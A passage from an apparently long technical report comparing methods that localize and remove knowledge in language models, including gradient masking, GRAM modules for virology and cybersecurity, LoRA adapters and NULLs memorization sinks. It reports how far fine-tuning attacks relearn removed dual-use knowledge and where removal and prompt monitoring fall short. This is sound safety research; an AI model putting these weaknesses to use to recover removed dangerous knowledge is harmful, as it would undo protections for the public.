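| After a step with the general weight masked | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

With more masked steps, the virology weight approaches 0.5 and the prediction approaches 1. Deleting the virology block still returns the prediction to 0.5, the value it would have had without the virology text.

Routing a few examples to one part of a network can also lead that part to learn related material. Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to one position in the internal vectors of a language model. After training, the words most closely aligned with that position included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, none of which they had routed. They call this absorption. They attribute it to the fact that a block that has learned a subject from labelled text also helps to predict unlabelled text on that subject, so the rest of the network has less to learn from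 that text. A DEMix expert can't absorb anything this way, because it runs only on text with its own label.

In the early version, deleting the virology region of a 700-million-parameter model raised its loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on a set of virology texts (by 1.69), so the team had to repair the model with a short round of fine-tuning.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

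In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the technique into Selective Gradient Masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of every layer for biology: one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in the feedforward network (FFN). Articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights. For a random tenth of the other articles, the team switched the reserved weights off so the rest of the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles updated all the weights. After training, the team set the reserved weights to zero.

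They compared this with two data filters. The weak filter left out the biology articles, and the strict one also left out articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives the compute penalty, which is how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A high penalty on biology means the removal was effective.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General subjects |
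|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed more biology than the strict filter and did less harm to related subjects. Absorption would explain this, since biology passages in a medical article could train the reserved weights while the rest of the article trained the other weights. Masking also came with a general penalty of 5%, or 6% by another figure from Shilov and colleagues. The filtered models have negative penalties because the compute saved by leaving out biology was used to train them on additional general text.

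In a relearning test, the masked model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to reach the biology loss of a model trained on everything. Those steps used 92 million biology tokens, about two-thirds of the biology text in the original training set. A model treated with RMU, a post-hoc unlearning method that scrambles its internal representation of unwanted text, needed 50 steps. The model trained on strictly filtered data also needed 350, and the weakly filtered one needed 325, so masking had almost no advantage over filtering, though it took seven times as many steps to undo as RMU.

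Masking did have a clear advantage over filtering when labels were wrong. The team trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, tried to remove the Spanish, and deliberately left some Spanish stories unlabelled. With a fifth of them unlabelled, 144 million Spanish tokens could update the model's general weights. After the team deleted the Spanish module, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the effect had leaked. A filter that missed the same stories would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. The leaked share also fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. But the masked model was worse at English than the filtered one. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its English was about as good as the filtered model's was 80% of the way through training.

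This method has a different problem when used for access control, because the Wikipedia model was already poor at biology before deletion. Its compute penalty was 85%, presumably because so few weights had to learn the subject by themselves. That doesn't matter if the developer wants to remove biology permanently, but it makes the model of little use to a vetted laboratory that needs biology. A looser version, which let biology articles update some of the shared weights, had a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% after.

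### What runs and what learns in GRAM

GRAM adds a small FFN for each dual-use domain beside the large one in every layer. The layer adds their outputs:

y = E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + m_N E_N(x)

E₁ is the large FFN, which always runs. Each mᵢ is 1 if that domain's module is on and 0 if it is off. Unlike FlexOlmo, GRAM has no router, so switching a module off doesn't change the weights given to the others.

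In the 800-million-parameter version, the large FFN has 6,400 neurons per layer and each module has 640. A module has 49.2 million parameters across all layers, about 6% of the model's size, compared with 59% for a FlexOlmo expert. Four modules add about a quarter to the parameters the developer has to store.

During training, the label on each batch of text determines which parts of the model run and which are updated. In the table, the shared parameters include the large FFN, the attention layers and the embeddings. The proportions in the table are for the 800-million-parameter model.

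| Batch | What runs | What updates |
|---|---|---|
| Virology text, half of batches | Shared parameters and virology module | Virology module only |
| Virology text, other half | Shared parameters and virology module | Both |
| General text, 80% of batches | Shared parameters | Shared parameters |
| General text, 20% of batches | Shared parameters and one random module | Both |

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simpler account, in which only the virology module learns from virology text. In the experiments, the shared parameters also learned from virology text about half the time, so removal in GRAM is approximate. Even if the shared parameters were frozen during all training on virology text, the virology module would still influence them indirectly when it ran on general text.

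A module trained only on virology papers can disturb the model's predictions about other subjects. To prevent this, Roland and colleagues switch modules on and off at random while the model trains on general text.

### The compute ratio

The team reports most results as a compute ratio, the same score it used for DEMix. The baseline is a model of the same size trained on all the data:

compute ratio = training steps at which the baseline had the same loss / training steps in the baseline's full run

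Suppose the baseline trains for 20,000 steps, and its loss on virology papers is 2.60 at step 10,000 and 2.50 at the end. If a GRAM model with its virology module off has a loss of 2.60, its compute ratio on virology is 10,000 / 20,000 = 0.5. It predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did halfway through training. The researchers find the matching step by fitting a smooth curve to the baseline's losses. They can extend the curve past the end of training, so a model better than the fully trained baseline scores above 1.

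Models also learn grammar, statistics and basic biology from general text, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that half of the virology knowledge is gone. As with the Harry Potter books, the target is the score of a model that never trained on the removed text.

### Stories on forty-eight topics

In their first experiment, Roland and colleagues used the two million computer-written children's stories from their test of DEMix. They gave each of the four small topics its own module in a 26-million-parameter model and used the other 44 topics as general text. For comparison, they trained five filtered models from scratch, one on the general text alone and four on the general text plus one small topic each.

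They also varied how often the four topics updated the shared parameters. The table shows the two extremes and the setting they chose. In the relearning test, they fine-tuned the model on 128 short sequences from each removed topic.

| Batches on the four topics that updated shared parameters | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
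| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 30% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Filtered models, for comparison | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Freezing the shared parameters more often improves removal but makes the model worse at everything else. At a freezing rate of 30%, GRAM came close to the filtered models in every column.

Scores varied widely by topic. With all modules off, GRAM scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines and 0.69 on stories about aliens, but 0.90 on bygone eras and 0.85 on cultural traditions. The filtered model's scores were almost the same. Both models evidently learned most of what they needed to write about the past from the general stories, and no choice of module could have prevented that.

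Switching on random modules also worked best at a moderate rate. When the team never switched one on for general batches, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with the modules off but 0.87 with one on. When they switched one on for about half of the general batches, both scores were around 0.93. When they did so for every general batch, the model came to depend on having a module on, and its score with the modules off fell to 0.79.

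The researchers also tested increasing the number of separate topics from 4 to 20. General performance stayed at about 0.88, and the model scored clearly higher on kept topics than on removed ones throughout. Removal became slightly less effective, probably because each module had less text to learn from. Twenty topics is still far fewer than the number of owners whose text goes into a large model.

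### Four dual-use domains in a larger model

The second experiment is closer to the intended use. The team trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text (educational web pages, computer code and scientific papers). They added about 40 million tokens for each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The general text included papers on other subjects in the same format, so that a low score on virology would reflect a lack of virology knowledge rather than unfamiliarity with scientific papers.

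They again compared GRAM with a set of five filtered models. They also compared it with a single filtered model that had a separate LoRA adapter for each domain, and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on the unwanted text as uncertain as possible. In the relearning test, they fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from a removed domain, just over 1% of that domain's training text, for up to 200 passes. The figures in the table are compute ratios averaged over five configurations, one with no dual-use domain and four with a single domain each.

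| Method | General text | Domains kept | Domains removed | Removed domains after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five filtered models | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtered model with LoRA adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Roland and colleagues conclude that GRAM removes a domain nearly as well as never training on it. The results before relearning support this, but after relearning, GRAM's score had risen by 0.09 and the filtered models' by 0.05, a difference larger than the reported uncertainty. The extra recovery probably comes from the virology and other dual-use text that updated GRAM's shared parameters. It is small compared with the recovery of MaxEnt, which regained most of what it had lost.

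GRAM's higher score on the domains it kept is weaker evidence than it looks. The team repeated the dual-use text in GRAM's training, raising it to three or four times its natural share, to make up for a technical problem described below. Training on all four domains may also have helped, because learning one domain can improve performance on another.

The effect of removal again varied greatly by domain. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. The last score means that, without the cybersecurity module, the model predicted security papers about as well as the full model had three-quarters of the way through training. The filtered model with only its virology adapter scored 0.72 on cybersecurity, so the high score was not a failure of the module. A model can learn a good deal about security from general text about computers.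 If that knowledge is enough for an attacker, neither GRAM nor filtering the specialist papers offers much protection.

The team measured only how well the models predict text. They didn't test whether removing the virology module makes it harder to plan an experiment or removing the cybersecurity module makes it harder to break into a computer. Prediction loss usually tracks performance on such tasks, but a small difference in loss could accompany a large difference in a particular dangerous skill, or the reverse.

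A developer can also turn a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. As this number increased, performance in the module's domain rose steadily to about the baseline's level, while general performance hardly changed.

### One training run in place of five

A developer has to train five models to offer these five configurations by filtering. GRAM used no more compute than a single ordinary run, because the team shortened its training slightly to offset the added neurons. Four modules can also be combined in 2⁴ = 16 ways, which would take 16 training runs with filtering.

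GRAM saves training runs only if the developer wants several versions of the model. A developer who wants to keep virology from every user needs only one filtered model, which takes one training run and removes the subject at least as well.

Roland and colleagues tested the most demanding combination by switching on all four modules, although the model had never trained with more than one running. The score fell only from 0.985 to 0.948 on virology and from 0.960 to 0.902 on general text. It was about 0.95 on nuclear physics and cybersecurity, and 0.84 on Lisp. A customer with full access would therefore get a slightly worse general model than a customer with none, which is awkward for a developer who wants to sell full access as the premium version.

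### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The team repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, giving larger models proportionally more text and keeping the dual-use share at 1%. They report results for the configuration that keeps virology and removes the other three domains.

| Parameters | Removed domains, filtering | Removed domains, GRAM | After relearning, filtering | After relearning, GRAM |
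|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every model size, and larger models fell further behind their baselines on the removed domains. The researchers suspect that a small model mostly learns general language, which any text can teach, while a larger one also learns specialist facts that it can't get from other text. The figures are averages over Lisp, nuclear physics and cybersecurity, and at 800 million parameters Lisp alone accounts for most of the drop. Roland and colleagues' blog post describes the widening gap as one on virology, but virology was the domain they kept in this series.

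Part of the improvement in the relearning test comes from its design. The test used the same half a million tokens at every model size, which was about a fifth of a domain's training text for the smallest model but only 0.2% for the largest. A real attacker would not be limited to that amount.

The compute ratio is also measured against a baseline that improves with model size. Roland and colleagues point out that, in absolute terms, the larger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. For safety, the absolute level of knowledge matters more. If a certain level of virology knowledge is dangerous, a large enough model might reach it with the module off, even with a lower compute ratio than a small model.

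The largest GRAM model, with 5 billion parameters, scored 1.51 on virology, as if it had trained on the subject for about 1.5 times as long as the baseline. Large models add up the gradients from several small batches before each update. In the smaller GRAM models, this mixed gradients from general text into the modules' updates and weakened them, which is why the team repeated the dual-use text so often. For the largest model, they fixed the mixing but kept the repetition. They believe the score would have been close to filtering's without the repetition. In a test at 200 million parameters, the fix raised the score on kept domains from 0.75 to 1.11 and left removal unchanged, so the removal figures in the table are probably sound. However, the results for 2 and 5 billion parameters come from one run each, and Kimi K3 uses about twenty times as many parameters per token as the largest GRAM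 model.

### LoRA adapters on a filtered model

The LoRA alternative did about as well as GRAM in the main experiment, and it is much simpler. The developer filters out all four domains, trains an ordinary model on the rest, and freezes it. Then they train one adapter per domain on that domain's text mixed with general text. In the experiments, each adapter had the same number of parameters as a GRAM module.

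Deleting an adapter removes its data's influence exactly if the filter caught everything, as with an expert added later to DEMix. This probably explains why the LoRA model scored lower than GRAM on removed domains after relearning, 0.56 against 0.63. Pretraining stays the same apart from the filtering, whereas GRAM requires changes to the model and the training program that Roland and colleagues think developers might prefer to avoid. A developer can retrain a faulty adapter without changing the rest of the model, or add one for a new domain later.

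The earlier conference abstract by Roland and colleagues reported that their method preserved capabilities better than LoRA. This advantage no longer appears in the main results of the final version, which gives LoRA an optimized mix of data. In a test with 100-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters by GRAM's method and GRAM's small FFNs by the LoRA method. The results depended on the training method and hardly at all on the kind of module.

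GRAM did better than LoRA adapters when several modules were on together. With all four LoRA adapters on, the score on general text fell from 0.95 to 0.76 and on virology from 0.95 to 0.78. Each adapter was trained alone on the same frozen model, and their corrections apparently interfere when added together. The researchers don't know why GRAM's modules combine better. A developer who sells only a few combinations could train an adapter for each one, which would take little compute compared with pretraining, but the researchers didn't test this.

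GRAM also handled missing labels better than filtering and LoRA did, which may matter more. The team removed the labels from half the training text of a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled half as general text, so the base model learned from any virology papers in it. GRAM ran unlabelled text through the shared parameters and all the modules, and updated them all, so that the right module could absorb it.

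| Method, with half the labels missing | General text | Domains removed | Removed domains after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Filtered model with LoRA adapters | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

GRAM removed far more than filtering did, but its lead shrank from 0.25 to 0.09 after relearning. Some of the dual-use knowledge must have stayed in the shared parameters, where a little fine-tuning could bring it back. The team also had to shrink the modules to an eighth of their usual size to get this result.

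The missing labels were spread at random, so the labelled half resembles the unlabelled half, which makes absorption easier. Real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of documents, such as a discussion of viruses in a forum about farming. The module may have learned little from its labelled papers that helps to predict such a discussion, so it may absorb less of it. Roland and colleagues list errors of this kind as future work, and describe the two advantages over LoRA as "two isolated experiments".

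*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a filter that removes single tokens instead of whole documents. It reduced unwanted capabilities as much as document filtering did, with less harm to other capabilities. At 1.8 billion parameters, it made training 7,000 times less compute-efficient in the unwanted domain. This figure isn't comparable with GRAM's ratios, because the experiments used different data and baselines. A LoRA design could use such a filter directly and lose less of the useful material around a dangerous passage.

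On this evidence, a developer with good labels and customers who each need one domain would do better with LoRA. GRAM is more attractive if the labels are poor or many customers need unusual combinations of domains. It might also do better with larger domains. Roland and colleagues note that 40 million tokens per domain is a favourable setting for LoRA, since earlier research suggests that small adapters can run out of capacity when trained on much more text.

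All these results come from models that have only been pretrained. Nobody has tested whether the separation lasts through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. BAR's results suggest that preserving it could be difficult, because reinforcement learning worked badly in BAR until the shared layers were allowed to change.

### When a model can work out what is missing

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues posted a summary of their work on the forum LessWrong, where readers objected that a capable model may be able to recover the knowledge removed with its virology module. The model could work it out from general biology, or learn it from papers that a user puts in the prompt.

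One reply in the discussion was that the objection also applies to data filtering, and that both methods still help. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can monitor users' prompts and step in before the model gives dangerous instructions. Making the model read millions of tokens of virology also takes more compute than using knowledge it already has.

This is a fair answer for a model that users can reach only through the developer. Monitoring gets harder if the model can search the web, because the developer then has to check what it finds as well as what users type. The developer can't monitor use once people have downloaded the weights, though Roland and colleagues suggest deleting dual-use modules before releasing a model openly. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to the same attack and present it as one layer of protection among several.

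The compute argument also weakens as models improve. If a model could reason well enough to fill in the gaps from a textbook, removing the module would only delay the model in recovering that knowledge. The length of that delay is unknown, and the experiments can't estimate it because their models were too small to work out much virology by reasoning.

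## NULLs: removing one document among millions

Each GRAM module covers a whole subject, but a removal request may concern something as small as one encyclopedia article or one author's essays. Giving each of Wikipedia's six million articles a full-size expert like FlexOlmo's would be infeasible. Even rank-1 adapters, the smallest tested in FlexMoRE, would total 8.7 trillion parameters, three times the size of Kimi K3.

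Most of that space would be wasted. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, count about 4 billion tokens in 6.5 million Wikipedia articles, or roughly 600 per article. A rank-1 adapter would have more than 2,000 parameters for each token in its article, and 600 tokens are far too few to train it well.

NULLs (Natively Unlearnable LLMs) avoids this by giving each source a different combination of neurons from a common pool. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan published NULLs in June 2026, building on an idea they introduced in *Memorization Sinks* (2025).

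### A hundred neurons from a pool of eight thousand

Each neuron in a feedforward network calculates one number from the token vector x and uses it to scale an output vector of its own. The network's result is the sum of these scaled vectors, so a developer can leave some neurons out of the sum. In NULLs, the sum is

y = Σ aₙ(x) vₙ, over the shared neurons and the current source's sinks

where aₙ(x) is the number that neuron n calculates and vₙ is its output vector. The shared neurons run for all text. A source's sinks are the neurons from the pool that run only when the model processes that source.

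The team trained a model with one billion parameters on Wikipedia and treated every article as a source. The model has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sink neurons, and each article gets 100 sinks from the pool. A pseudo-random function uses the article's ID number to pick them, so the article gets the same 100 each time it appears in training.

The expected number of sinks that two articles have in common is

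100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25

About 28% of article pairs share no neurons. But with six million articles, each neuron in the pool serves 6,000,000 × 100 / 8,000 = 75,000 of them, so only an article's combination of 100 neurons is unique to it. Giving every article 100 private neurons would require a pool 75,000 times as large.

### Why an article's own facts collect in its sinks

Ghosal and colleagues first tried a stricter scheme based on gradient routing, in which repeated texts could update only certain reserved neurons and all other text updated the rest. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one because the repeated texts did not update its other neurons. Deleting the reserved neurons also made it worse at unrelated text, since the other neurons had learned to work with them active. GRAM reduces both problems by relaxing the restriction and switching modules on at random.

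When the model trains on an article, the shared neurons and the article's sinks all learn from it, because NULLs doesn't block any updates. The separation happens between passes over the article, when the model trains on other text and partly forgets the article.

Suppose the model's grasp of a fact found in only one article is the sum of a shared part and a sink part, with a target of 1. Each time the model trains on the article, both parts rise by half the gap between their sum and 1. Before the next pass, training on other articles erases 80% of the shared part. Each sink is active for only one in eighty of those articles, so the sink part loses only 2%. The first pass raises each part from 0 to 0.5, and the table shows both parts just before each later pass.

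| Just before | Shared part | Sink part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second pass | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Third pass | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Fourth pass | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Fifth pass | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

As the sinks retain more of the fact, less error remains to train the shared neurons on it again. With the sinks off, the model's knowledge of the fact before the fifth pass is only 0.02. Without any protected neurons, its knowledge would fall to 0.2 before every pass, regardless of the number of passes.

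When many articles repeat a fact, however, training on the other articles refreshes it in the shared neurons between passes over any one article. The shared part of the model therefore predicts most of the fact, leaving little for that article's sinks to learn.

Real training roughly follows this pattern. Ghosal and colleagues tracked the loss on a story that appeared every 40 training steps. The loss swung up and down as an ordinary model learned and forgot the story, but it stayed lower and varied less in the model with sinks. They also proved, for a simplified setting, that the amount of forgetting depends on how many steps the model spends on other examples and how similar those examples are.

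Their 2025 design only partly removed memorized text. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, dropping the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and on unseen ones. In their small-scale experiments, each text used 30% of the pool, so two texts shared 30% of their sinks, compared with 1.25% in the Wikipedia model. The smaller overlap may explain much of the improvement in NULLs, whose sinks leaked more when the team increased the overlap.

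### Three kinds of facts in a Wikipedia article

To test removal, the team compared the NULLs model with a reference model retrained without the target article. They used the truth ratio, which compares the probability a model gives to a true answer with the probability it gives to false ones. A higher ratio means the model favours the true answer more strongly, and a ratio near 1 means it hardly distinguishes true answers from false ones.

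The team sorted the facts in the target articles into three groups:

- unique facts, which the retrained model doesn't know
- inferred facts, which it can work out from other text
- shared facts, which also appear in related articles

Turning off the article's sinks sharply lowered the truth ratio on unique facts, to about the level of the retrained model. It hardly changed the ratio on inferred and shared facts, which the retrained model also learned. NULLs therefore passed this test, unlike gradient ascent and NPO.

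When the team switched off an article's sinks, they switched on those of the next-closest article, so the shared neurons weren't running alone. This is a sensible way to run the model, but it makes the result harder to interpret. A shared fact may have survived in the shared neurons, as the theory predicts, or in the sinks of a neighbouring article that also states it. Running the model with no sinks would help distinguish these explanations, and the result would matter to a developer who had to remove both articles.

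An audit of a different design shows that a model can still get a deleted fact from a neighbouring entry. Limited memory language models keep their facts in an outside database, so deleting an entry should delete the fact. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, made 12,228 such deletions and checked each with the database connected and disconnected. With the database disconnected, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of cases. With it connected, the rate ranged from 0.7% for the original database to 13.6% for one they had filled with near-duplicates. For example, if they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the model could still find one that gave Washington, D.C. as the seat of the US government.

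Some of this is legitimate, because information from a source that nobody asked to remove should survive. But the audit shows why a test of NULLs should report the source of any surviving answer.

### The Harry Potter test

In the second experiment, the team removed a larger source. They trained another one-billion-parameter model on 3.8 billion tokens from web pages in the C4 collection and the seven Harry Potter books. They grouped the web pages into 5,000 clusters by meaning and treated the books as one more cluster. The reference was a model of the same size trained on the web pages alone.

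With the books' sinks off, the model matched the reference on both its loss on the books' text and its truth ratio on 200 fill-in-the-blank questions. It did better than the reference on both measures when the sinks were on, so it had learned something from the books that could be removed.

The model also held up against two attempts to recover the text. In the first, an automated search looked for strings of tokens that would make the model reproduce passages from the books. The score was the adversarial compression ratio:

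ratio = length of the reproduced passage / length of the shortest prompt that produces it

If a 10-token prompt yields a 50-token passage, the ratio is 5. This suggests that the model has stored the passage, because the prompt is too short to contain it. With the sinks off, the ratios were similar to those of the retrained model.

In the second test, on relearning, the team fine-tuned each model on part of the books and measured the loss on another part. NULLs with the sinks off relearned at about the same rate as the reference, a slightly better result than GRAM's and far better than NPO's.

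The Harry Potter books are a convenient choice, though, because their invented names and places set them apart from most web pages. A source that overlapped more with the rest of the collection would be harder to separate. The model was also weak. It was trained on fewer than four tokens per parameter, far fewer than developers normally use, and even with the sinks on, it continued the first book's opening sentence with a muddle of characters and half-sentences. A stronger model would have memorized more of the books, so removing them would have been a harder test.

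### Little sign of a loss in performance

The team compared NULLs with an ordinary transformer that had the same number of parameters.

| Model | ARC-Easy | Winogrande | PIQA | SciQ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NULLs | 42.8 | 53.0 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 56.0 |
| Ordinary transformer | 43.4 | 51.0 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 55.5 |

These are percentages of correct answers to questions about science and common sense, and all the differences are small enough to be due to chance. NULLs also did about as well as the other model on facts found in only one Wikipedia article. However, on Winogrande both models scored barely above the 50% or so expected from guessing, so that test could easily miss a real loss in ability.

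The number of sinks per source limits how much the model learns. In tests on a quarter of Wikipedia, increasing it from 50 to 250 while holding the overlap between sources constant raised the average truth ratio on article-specific facts from about 1 to 5.8. So with 50 sinks, the model learned almost nothing specific to an article. More sinks had no consistent effect on how well removal worked, but they require a bigger pool. At the Wikipedia model's overlap, 250 sinks per article would need a pool of 20,000 neurons instead of 8,000.

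Nobody has tested NULLs in a model with more than one billion parameters. Boglioni and colleagues provide some related evidence from a model with seven billion. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and let each group's details update only its own 5% of most of the model's weights. The resulting model did about as well on general benchmarks as one trained without these restrictions. But separating six groups is much easier than separating six million sources, and they started from a model that was already trained.

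### Choosing which source to switch on

During training, the program has each article's number, but a user's question comes without one. NULLs therefore estimates the source by averaging the internal vectors of the prompt's tokens and comparing the result with a stored vector for each source. It then switches on the sinks of the closest match.

The model can use the sinks of only one source at a time. A question that compares two novels needs facts from the articles on both, but the model gets the sinks for only one of them, or for a third article whose topic falls between the two. The team leaves such questions to future work. FlexOlmo's router, by contrast, chooses experts separately for each token and can run several at once.

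The stored vectors also take up space. A vector in a model of this size typically has about 2,000 numbers, so six million vectors would hold 12 billion numbers, twelve times the model's parameter count. The vectors can be kept in slower memory because the model uses them only for the search. They also contain information about the articles, so a developer who removes an article should delete its vector too.

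### Deleting neurons that other articles use

The simplest way to remove an article is to make its combination of sinks unavailable. This takes no training and doesn't affect the other articles. But every weight stays in place, so anyone with a copy of the weights who knew or could work out the combination could switch the article back on. That risk may be acceptable if the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Before releasing the weights, the developer would want to delete the neurons themselves.

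Deleting one article's 100 sinks costs any other article 1.25 of its own on average, which probably does little harm. But the losses add up. After r deletions, the share of the pool that remains is about

(1 − 100/8,000)ʳ = 0.9875ʳ

After 55 deletions, half the pool is gone, and the average remaining article has lost half its sinks. After a thousand deletions, almost none of the pool is left. NULLs can switch off any of six million articles, but it can permanently delete only a few dozen before the model starts to lose much of what it learned from the other articles.

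Even permanent deletion would remove an article only approximately, because training on it also updated the shared neurons, the attention layers, the embeddings and, where articles' neuron combinations overlap, neurons that remain in the pool. The only evidence that little of the article survives there comes from tests, and the design offers no guarantee like FlexOlmo's.

### When the request doesn't match the label

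As with the other designs, the developer has to define the sources before training. The team suggests that developers might define one source per publisher or author for copyright, and one per document for privacy requests. They tested only single documents and clusters of related pages, and always removed a source exactly as they had defined it.

Neither choice suits the newspaper archive from the start of this report well. Suppose the archive has 10,000 articles, each labelled as its own source, and 200 of them cover the same polluting factory. The shared neurons will store the facts those 200 articles repeat, as they do other widely repeated facts. Switching off all 10,000 combinations won't remove these facts, although a model retrained without the archive might know nothing about the factory. So even if switching off any one article's combination closely matches retraining without that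 article, switching off all of them may not match retraining without the archive.

If the developer labels the archive as a single source, the repeated facts are more likely to be stored in its sinks. But then the whole archive gets 100 neurons, as many as one Wikipedia article, unless the developer gives larger sources more. The team has not tested sources of very unequal size.

Copies cause trouble here, as in DEMix, because a news story that forty websites carry under different labels is not specific to any of them. In the 2025 experiments, Ghosal and colleagues deliberately gave some repetitions of a story the wrong ID. The sinks still worked well with up to 10% wrong IDs, but at 50% they isolated the story much less effectively. A developer would therefore have to find most copies of a text before training and give them the same label.

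### What later training might undo

The team has not tested whether a NULLs model keeps its sources separate after post-training. Fine-tuning on questions about an article could copy its facts into the shared neurons. The team suggests adding a penalty to the training loss to discourage this, but has not tried it.

Boglioni and colleagues avoided the problem in their own models by leaving the last two layers out of the part that stored personal details, then training only those two layers to answer questions. This worked for teaching a question-and-answer format with about 300,000 tokens, but BAR's results suggest that it would not be enough for a full assistant.

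*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a way to separate what a model learns during reinforcement learning. The method adds two adapters to a finished base model and uses a monitor to flag suspect behaviour. The flags control which examples update the adapter the developer will keep, and the developer later switches off the other adapter. This could keep an unwanted habit out of the final assistant, but it doesn't address whether facts that were separate after pretraining stay separate.

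### Grouping documents by topic

Clustered gradient routing, from the German research centre CISPA, is also meant to separate training data inside one model. In *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026), an algorithm groups the training texts by meaning. A small router then selects which of the model's separate blocks of parameters should receive most of the update from each group. All the blocks run for all text, so the finished model, unlike NULLs, doesn't have to infer a source.

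However, the developer can't simply switch a block off, because the rest of the model has always worked with it running. To remove a text, the developer applies an existing post-hoc unlearning method to the block that holds it. On the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks, this preserved more of the model's other abilities than existing methods did, while forgetting and the remaining privacy risk were about the same. *Learn to be Unlearned* therefore offers a way to reduce the damage that unlearning does to neighbouring knowledge, but gives no reason to expect the removed text to be harder to relearn.

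Pouransari and colleagues at Apple tested hierarchical memories, which are closer to NULLs, at a much larger scale. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 groups, split each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this until they had 65,536 groups. Groups at each level can have their own block of feedforward neurons, and a document uses the blocks of the groups it belongs to. Their largest model has 1.4 billion parameters that always run and 21.1 billion in the blocks, of which it loads 153 million at a time.

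Apple wanted to let a phone keep most of a model's knowledge in slow storage. The 1.4-billion-parameter model averaged 49.7% on tests of specific knowledge without the blocks and 54.9% with them, but the version with the blocks had also trained for twice as long. A version with one ordinary block of the same size for all text scored 51.3% after the same longer training. Separating knowledge by topic therefore seems to have improved the model, which gives developers a reason to do it even if they never need to remove anything.

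The evidence on removal is preliminary. Disabling the best-matching sixteenth of the blocks cut a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on the atomic numbers of chemical elements from 70% to 20%. The researchers didn't compare this with a retrained model or try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. Since even the smallest groups hold about 49,000 documents on average, a block contains text from many owners. Nobody has built a similar hierarchy that follows ownership, with one block for a publisher and smaller ones for its articles, but it might solve the problem of the newspaper's repeated facts.

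## EMO and ordinary mixture-of-experts models: whether experts can be dropped by topic

Many large open-weight models already contain thousands of experts, which their developers added to save computation. If each expert had learned its own subject, a developer could remove an existing model's knowledge of biology without having planned for it.

Recent mixture-of-experts models have enough experts to make dropping some by topic plausible. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes three such models, and *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) describes a fourth, Cohere's Command A+. The table adds Kimi K3 for comparison.

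| Model | Experts per layer | Chosen for each token | Also running for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 128 | 8 | A dense feedforward network |
| Command A+ | 128 | 8 | One expert |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 256 | 8 | One expert |
| Intern-S2 | 256 | 8 | One expert |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | Two experts |

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 10,240 experts across its 40 layers. Whether any of them correspond to a topic depends on how the router learned to use them.

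### How load balancing spreads a topic

Developers usually rely on load balancing, as Branch-Train-MiX did, to stop the router from neglecting some experts. The standard penalty is much like the one in Branch-Train-MiX:

penalty = N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

where N is again the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it.

Programs often calculate the penalty separately on each GPU, which may hold only a few documents at a time. Suppose a layer has four experts, and one GPU holds a medical paper while another holds a court opinion. If the medical paper uses only experts 1 and 2, half the time each, its penalty is 4 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2. If it uses all four equally, the penalty is 1. Training therefore pushes the router to spread each document over all four experts.

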